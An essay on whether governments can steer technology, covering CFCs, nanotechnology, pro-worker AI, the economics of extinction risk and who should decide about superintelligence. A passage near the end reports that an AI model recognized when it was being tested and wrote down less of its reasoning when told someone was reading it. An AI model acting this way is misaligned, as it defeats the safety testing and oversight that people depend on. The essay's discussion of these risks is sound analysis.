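The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required people to give up useful chemicals. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans because they were cheap, stable and non-toxic, but CFCs were also damaging the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The countries that signed agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. They also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty and threatened to ban imports of goods made with them. Within a decade, production and use had fallen by more than 80%.

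Sceptics say the Montreal Protocol succeeded because industry already had substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. She compared them with counts for 28 industrial pollutants that were unrelated to ozone and had followed a similar trend before 1987. After the treaty, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to those for the other pollutants.

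That figure counts a patent more than once if it mentions more than one substitute, as many do. When Dugoua counted each patent once and compared the total with a weighted blend of similar chemicals, the rise was about 135%. The lower figure is safer, and it still means patenting more than doubled. Both figures include the effect of later amendments and of the national laws that implemented the treaty.

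The sceptics are right that chemists had known of these molecules for decades. Some manufacturers started to develop them in the late 1970s, but stopped around 1981 because the substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and no government seemed likely to require them. Nobody had yet worked out how to make most of them cheaply, whether they were toxic, or how to redesign equipment to use them. After the treaty was signed, patenting rose gradually over several years. It would have jumped immediately if companies had been keeping finished inventions secret. As the research progressed, governments found it easier to agree on deeper cuts, and by 1992 they had replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

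The treaty is better evidence that governments can steer technology than Bush's stem cell limits, because the case that those limits hastened an alternative is weak. Bush limited money for the research itself, whereas the treaty restricted a product and left research free, so whoever developed a good substitute could sell it to a very large market.

But governments had judged the substitutes mainly by their effect on ozone. Many of the new chemicals also warm the climate, and some trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments had largely got the change in technology they chose in 1987, but in 2016 they had to amend the treaty to reduce the use of these substitutes too.

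### What became of nanotechnology

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, even though they were never banned. Kurzweil reported a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-copying machines would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner (Kurzweil and Dertouzos), and the decade has three years left. The three main explanations for why these machines don't exist have very different implications for whether people can steer technology.

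#### Physics

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to handle every atom near the reaction at once, and there is no room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to them and not come off.

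Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In a debate that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, he pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes already bring molecules together in the right position without gripping each atom. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and asked how anything like them could make steel or a silicon chip, and the two never reached agreement.

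Smalley's argument was too strong, at least about stickiness. In 1989 researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2003 a Japanese team used a tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. But a single tip moving one atom at a time is too slow for manufacturing. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, so a tip that placed a million atoms a second, far faster than any today, would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram. A trillion such tips could do it in about 14 hours, which is why Drexler wanted machines that build more machines.

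In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing might become, or what range of products it could make. The committee recommended experiments to find out.

If physics rules out assemblers, Kurzweil was wrong about them, but their absence is not the result of people steering technology away from them. Living cells prove that molecular assembly works only for soft materials in water. We still don't know whether hard machines could do the same with diamond or metal.

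#### Funding

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, two months before Joy's essay appeared. The initiative has since coordinated more than $40 billion of federal spending. It covers almost any work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres, and most of the money went to materials, electronics and medicine. Researchers developed better coatings, batteries and drug carriers, including the tiny fatty particles that deliver Covid vaccines. Very little of the money went to assemblers. A draft of the 2003 law that gave the programme a statutory basis called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but Congress changed this to a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join up without a machine to place them.

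Drexler and his supporters blamed scientists and businesses who feared that talk of grey goo would frighten the public and endanger their grants. The argument over safety had also spread to materials. In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organization, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, partly because nobody knew what the particles would do inside the body. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In July 2004 the two academies reported that they had found no evidence that self-copying machines would arrive in the foreseeable future. They rejected a moratorium, but wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and companies to avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

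If funding choices explain why assemblers have not been built, Kurzweil was badly wrong about timing, because officials would have delayed the technology for decades without banning anything. However, many other governments also started nanotechnology programmes, and private investors were free to fund assemblers. It would be surprising if they had all passed over a practical technology just because American officials found it embarrassing.

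#### Demand

At least one investor did bet on assemblers. In 1997 the software entrepreneur James Von Ehr founded Zyvex, in Texas, to build one. The company turned to products it could sell sooner, such as carbon nanotube materials and microscope tools. Drexler had expected each step toward assemblers to pay for the next, but most of the early steps had cheaper alternatives. Chipmakers, for example, kept shrinking their components by printing them with light, so they had little reason to pay for a slow way of placing atoms.

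Dertouzos had warned Kurzweil about this. After watching about 50 companies emerge from his laboratory at MIT, he thought a successful technology needed both a wild idea and a disciplined judgement of what people would find useful. If Dertouzos was right, Kurzweil's trend toward smaller devices was real but did not lead to the machine Kurzweil expected, because engineers could meet the demand for small devices in other ways.

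Lack of demand seems the best of the three explanations, though it overlaps with the physics explanation, since more people would have paid for the early steps if they had been easier. If it is right, nanotechnology is a weak precedent for restraint, because people gave up little that they could have had.

Kurzweil could still be right that assemblers will arrive, even if he is wrong about the date. In December 2025, the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described an 11-qubit quantum processor made by positioning single phosphorus atoms in silicon. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies is trying to build structures with molecules that add or remove atoms at chosen points. Biochemists can now design proteins that fold predictably, which Drexler considered the first step toward assemblers, and David Baker shared a Nobel Prize for such work in 2024. None of these methods is close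 to a general-purpose assembler, but AI that does research could speed up their development.

Unlike assemblers, each generation of AI models has attracted enough customers and investors to pay for the next, so a government could not change AI's direction just by declining to fund it.

### Should AI assist workers or replace them?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want governments to favour AI that makes human skills more valuable. They illustrate the choice with two imaginary systems for aircraft repair, both of which could keep aircraft flying. One uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each repair, which makes a mechanic's training less valuable. The other makes that training more valuable by suggesting tests to a trained mechanic, doing the paperwork and creating realistic practice cases.

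Acemoglu and colleagues divide technologies into five kinds: those that make workers better at their existing tasks, improve existing machines, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks for people. They consider only the last kind certain to help workers. They think companies neglect it because automation looks more profitable, and because many AI researchers' highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities. Their proposals include tax reform, grants, stronger competition and legal protection for workers' expertise.

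The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will help workers. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he points out that education also makes existing experts less scarce by letting more people do expert work, yet nobody calls schools anti-worker. He adds that economists justify taxing fossil fuels because the price leaves out a specific cost, pollution. He thinks Acemoglu and colleagues have not clearly identified a comparable cost for AI.

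Taxes may provide part of an answer. In 2020 Acemoglu and two other economists estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. At those rates, a company can save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no more productive. Officials could remove that advantage without having to predict which inventions are good for workers. Gans's objection is much stronger against grants for particular products, which do require that prediction.

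#### Whether automation wins on cost

Barnett and colleagues call the choice between assisting and replacing workers false. They accept that AI will assist people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited, but expect full automation to prevail in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues reply, in effect, that most work requires judgement, and that an automatic system has to be nearly flawless, whereas an assistant can be useful even if it often makes mistakes.

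Which of them is right depends on how reliable AI is and how much mistakes cost. Suppose a mechanic with an AI assistant costs $50 per inspection and misses one serious fault in every 10,000 inspections, while an automatic system costs $5 but misses one in 1,000. If each missed fault costs the airline $100,000, the average cost per inspection, including missed faults, is $60 with the mechanic and $105 with the automatic system. The automatic system becomes cheaper once it misses fewer than about one in 1,800. The rapid progress in AI therefore favours Mechanize.

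In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a chess tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, and people took this as proof that humans and machines work best together. By the late 2010s a human partner added little or nothing to the best programs. But people still pay to watch humans play, and many may likewise prefer a human nurse or teacher even if a machine is cheaper.

Governments can influence when automation becomes the cheaper option. If a court made the airline pay $1 million for each missed fault, the automatic system would have to miss fewer than about one in 6,900 before it saved money. Liability would give less protection to the cleaners in Mechanize's example, since a badly cleaned room harms hardly anyone. A tax on automation could protect their jobs for longer, but would also make cleaning more expensive.

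The earlier successes at steering technology are only partly encouraging for AI. A fuel tax and a ban on CFCs both apply to something an inspector can measure. A company can use the same AI model to advise a mechanic or replace a clerk, so it is much harder to tax one use and spare the other. Aghion and colleagues also found signs that inventors learned much more from others working on the same type of car than from those working on the other type, which helped each type build on its own success. But a better general-purpose AI model improves both the tools that assist workers and those that replace them. Governments probably have more influence over how companies use AI, for example in publicly funded hospitals and schools, than over what the underlying models can do.

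#### When to stop steering

The case for creating jobs through technology also depends on how else people could be supported. Korinek's *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* assumes that everyone able to work should have a well-paid job, either because work gives life meaning or because supporting people in other ways would be too hard politically. If a country could easily support people who had lost their jobs, it would have less reason to hold back a machine that does the work better.

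Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, model this point mathematically. As technology reduces the value of labour, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, especially where the safety net is poor. Beyond a critical point, the benefits of steering decline because there is less to gain from making labour more productive. Governments should then rely more on redistributing income, and steer technology toward human well-being instead of jobs. So even if Barnett and colleagues are right about the long run, it may be worth favouring assistants for some years, provided governments use those years to prepare other ways for people to live.

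Few governments have started to steer technology. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), shaping AI's effects on work was barely on the American policy agenda before 2026, and the proposals that followed did not form a coherent plan.

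## What counts as the greater good, and who decides

A government that can steer technology still has to choose where to steer it. In a 2000 essay for the Extropy Institute, Max More recognized that evidence alone might not end his argument with Bill Joy, because he suspected that they disagreed about basic values as well as facts. To More, Joy seemed to value safety, stability and caution above all, while he himself cared more about relieving humanity's old ills and overcoming its limits. He found mere survival inadequate. Even if halting development improved the odds of survival, he wrote, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress.

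### Precaution and its opposite

Many environmental agreements include the precautionary principle, a rule for acting on dangers that scientists have not yet proved. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

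In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a stronger version, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this version, people should take precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. The activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The principle applies to any harm, however small or temporary, and does not mention cost.

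More thought all such rules favoured the status quo, because they count what might go wrong with a technology and ignore what goes wrong without it. He wrote an alternative after a conference in 2004. Under *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, and several rules follow:

- Anyone who proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
- Decision makers rely on science and explicit forecasts, and count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms.
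- They treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.
- They consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable, and they keep it in proportion to the harm.
- They arrange in advance to revisit the decision.

The 2003 campaign against nanoparticles shows how these principles differ in practice. According to ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003), shops were already selling sunscreens that contained nanoparticles, including some for children. Regulators did not test a nanoscale ingredient if they had already approved the same substance in larger particles. Two studies had recently suggested that carbon nanotubes could damage the lungs of mice. ETC Group wanted a mandatory moratorium.

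If we extend the Rio rule to human health, a government could not wait for proof that nanotubes harm people before acting, since lung damage can be permanent. But it would have to choose a cost-effective measure, such as masks and sealed equipment for factory workers. Under the Wingspread rule, sunscreen makers would have to show that their products were harmless. Nobody can prove that completely, so the result would depend on how much evidence the regulator demanded.

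Under More's principle, ETC Group would have to show that severe harm was reasonably likely, and take into account any skin cancers that better sunscreens might prevent. Studies of nanotubes in the lungs of mice are weak evidence about other particles on human skin, so a moratorium on sunscreens would probably fail this test. In a lecture on nanotechnology, More (2006) suggested alternatives to restriction, such as industry standards, published score cards and pressure from investors. But a company with no duty to prove safety has little reason to look for dangers, and if nobody tests a product, its critics can't meet the burden of proof.

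Officials replied to ETC Group that halting research would keep scientists from learning about nanoparticles that already exist (Taipei Times, 2003). That is a good argument against stopping research but a poor one against stopping sales. People who accept the precautionary principle can also disagree about what it requires. According to Nanotechnology Now, Chris Phoenix's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought the principle could be applied safely, but opposed a complete moratorium because it expected research to go underground.

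In 2004 the British academies advised testing nanoparticles as new chemicals but not banning them. That advice is close to the Rio rule, and More might have accepted some of it. Moderate people on both sides can often agree when a test is cheap and a mistake would do limited harm. The burden of proof matters much more for superintelligence, because nobody knows how to prove either safety or danger in advance. The *Statement on Superintelligence* puts that burden on developers, as the Wingspread group would, while More's principle puts it on those who want a halt. More's principle also gives proven threats priority over hypothetical ones and irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and these two rules conflict when the threat is extinction.

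### How much risk is growth worth?

None of these principles specifies how much danger a given benefit justifies. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates this for AI under simple assumptions. Each year that people run the AI raises consumption per person by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off. A planner chooses when to stop to maximize expected welfare, counting death as zero.

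The planner should continue until a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk. In this example, that is 10 times. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about 6 times a year's consumption, since Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from additional goods.

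How fast the ratio rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so the ratio reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as now. That takes 40 years, and the planner accepts a 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 33%, chance of extinction along the way in return for the added consumption.

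If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much welfare as the one before, the ratio reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. The planner then stops after four and a half years and accepts a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts in either case, because the ratio is above the new limit of 5 from the beginning.

Welfare also has a ceiling in the second case. On a scale where an American's life today scores 6, infinite wealth scores only 7. If the alternative were no growth at all, people should therefore accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction to become infinitely rich at once. Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year, which would provide half of that gain anyway after discounting, so the limit falls to about 7%. This model treats the danger as a single risk at the moment people adopt AI, and gives these limits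 on how large it may be:

| Welfare from each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the one before | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the one before | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the one before | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column supports part of More's case against delay. If AI halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, it could be worth a much larger risk, because in the model extra years of life do not lose their value as extra goods do. Cures are therefore a much better reason than wealth to take the risk, unless utility is close to logarithmic.

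Jones points out that his planner considers a 10% chance of extinction no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction far worse, since a population can recover from losing 10% of its members but not from extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a similar model, cautions that the way a person trades consumption today against consumption later may not show how much risk of extinction humanity should tolerate.

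Jones also notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the last and the yearly risk is 2%, a person with average American consumption would refuse to start the AI. Someone who consumes half as much would want it to run for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%. The two agree on the facts and have the same attitude to risk, but the poorer person has more to gain.

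### Counting people who do not exist yet

Jones's planner chooses how much to use AI, but cannot make it safer by waiting. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), examines the loss from waiting, which at first looks enormous. An advanced civilization might settle the nearby galaxies, and Bostrom cautiously estimates that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible human lives.

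But those galaxies will last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that future, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose the same amount on average. So Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This assumes that possible future lives count as much as present ones. He acknowledged that someone who cares only about people alive today should put more weight on speed, since those people will die if the technology comes too late.

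Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the consequences of that second view. He gives people now alive 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy when

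(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

The 97% applies only to a choice between now and never. If research is making AI safer, some delay can be worthwhile, as in Carlsmith's calculation. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of a little over seven years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He would therefore build it quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

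In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent under present circumstances. The label leaves out Bostrom's pause, but the plan depends on that pause. If competition prevents the pause, or the system is already dangerous during testing, people will have hurried toward the danger without getting the safety research. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom describes the focus on existing people as one part of a more plausible view, not the view he would endorse overall.

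### Controlling a technology before anyone understands it

Jones and Bostrom mostly assume that someone knows the risks. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why people usually lack this knowledge when they most need it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, companies could easily have given up CFCs around 1930, when they had just begun making them, but nobody suspected a danger to the ozone layer. By the time chemists warned of it in 1974, refrigerators and air conditioners around the world relied on CFCs.

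Michael Dertouzos was even more sceptical in *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), his reply to Joy. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. The US Defense Department later built the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors could share machines instead of buying more. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which was not their original purpose. Dertouzos also distrusted hindsight, so he thought a technology's effects might never become clear. He wanted research to continue, with people "ready to stop, when danger is imminent".

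His examples show that people are bad at predicting how others will use an invention. But a particular danger can be easier to foresee than an invention's overall effect. Szilárd, for example, anticipated the atomic bomb years before anyone built one. If nobody can foresee anything, the promised cures are also in doubt, so ignorance is no reason to continue rather than stop. And people who wait until danger is imminent may no longer be able to stop, as Collingridge feared.

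People need less foresight when they can undo a decision, and Collingridge recommended technologies that are easy to correct. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 10% chance of a permanent harm worth −200. Adopting it everywhere is worth −11 on average, so a ban would be better. But if a small trial would reveal the harm after only 5 units of damage, and adoption could then stop, running the trial first is worth 8.5 on average, even without a better forecast. Bostrom applies the same idea when he makes the launch of superintelligence depend on safety tests. Jones cites a result by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that delaying adoption of such a technology can be best when its harms are partly irreversible.

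A trial helps only if it reveals the harm in time. If it misses the harm half the time, the plan is worth −1.25 and the ban is better again. A dangerous AI model could pass every stage if it recognized its tests. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The order of the stages matters too, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

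### Who may decide

The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can consent to the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, few of whom had agreed. Even if the company chose the best possible date, people could still question its legitimacy, that is, its right to choose for them.

Companies currently make most of these decisions. According to Rodriguez, each company sets its own safety limits, grades its own models and can change the limits when it likes. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. Rodriguez adds that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released the model anyway. Companies know their models best and can act quickly, but they answer to investors and customers, who are a small share of the people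 at risk.

An elected government has a better claim to decide, since voters can remove it. But the US government answers to only about 4% of the world's people, and extinction would kill the rest too. A treaty could represent many more of them, though some of the governments that signed it would be dictatorships. The treaty could also be hard to end. Bostrom warns that a strict worldwide ban might become permanent, because nobody anywhere could continue the work. He thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. If the officials in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

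More (2006) distrusted popular opinion and asked decision makers to use science instead of people's fears. The Rio and Wingspread texts, by contrast, call for public participation. Scientists are the right people to estimate the chance of a disaster, but they have no special authority over how much a poor family's gains should count, or whether people not yet born should count at all. Jones's and Bostrom's results depend heavily on such judgements, so an expert who recommends a date for superintelligence has already made them, perhaps without stating them.

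Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, but she does not give the wording of the survey question. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans which of two priorities the government should have. About 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. Gallup's question is more informative because it includes a tradeoff. But it does not mention possible effects of slower development, such as delayed cures or falling behind China, and someone who wants better data security may not want a halt. The answers are good evidence that most Americans would accept some delay for safety, but they don't show how much.

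In November 2026, AI leaders argued over whether people should ever hand such decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams. Axios then reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give superintelligent AI the power to decide, and believe that in many cases humanity should. Sam Altman of OpenAI, like Wang, supported human control. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wants AI to stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

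The case for a handover resembles More's case against delay. If an AI could run hospitals better than people do, patients would die needlessly each year that people stayed in charge. Others worry more about the AI's owners than about the AI itself. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, denies that superintelligence is coming and fears the people who would use AI to rule.

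Amodei's distinction is sensible but hard to maintain. An AI that assesses one disability claim is completing a task. If it assesses every claim and the agency dismisses its human assessors, the AI largely decides who gets help, and officials would struggle to take the work back even if voters told them to. An agency could avoid this by keeping enough trained staff to resume the work. That would be expensive, and a company would find it hard to do if its competitors had dismissed their staff.
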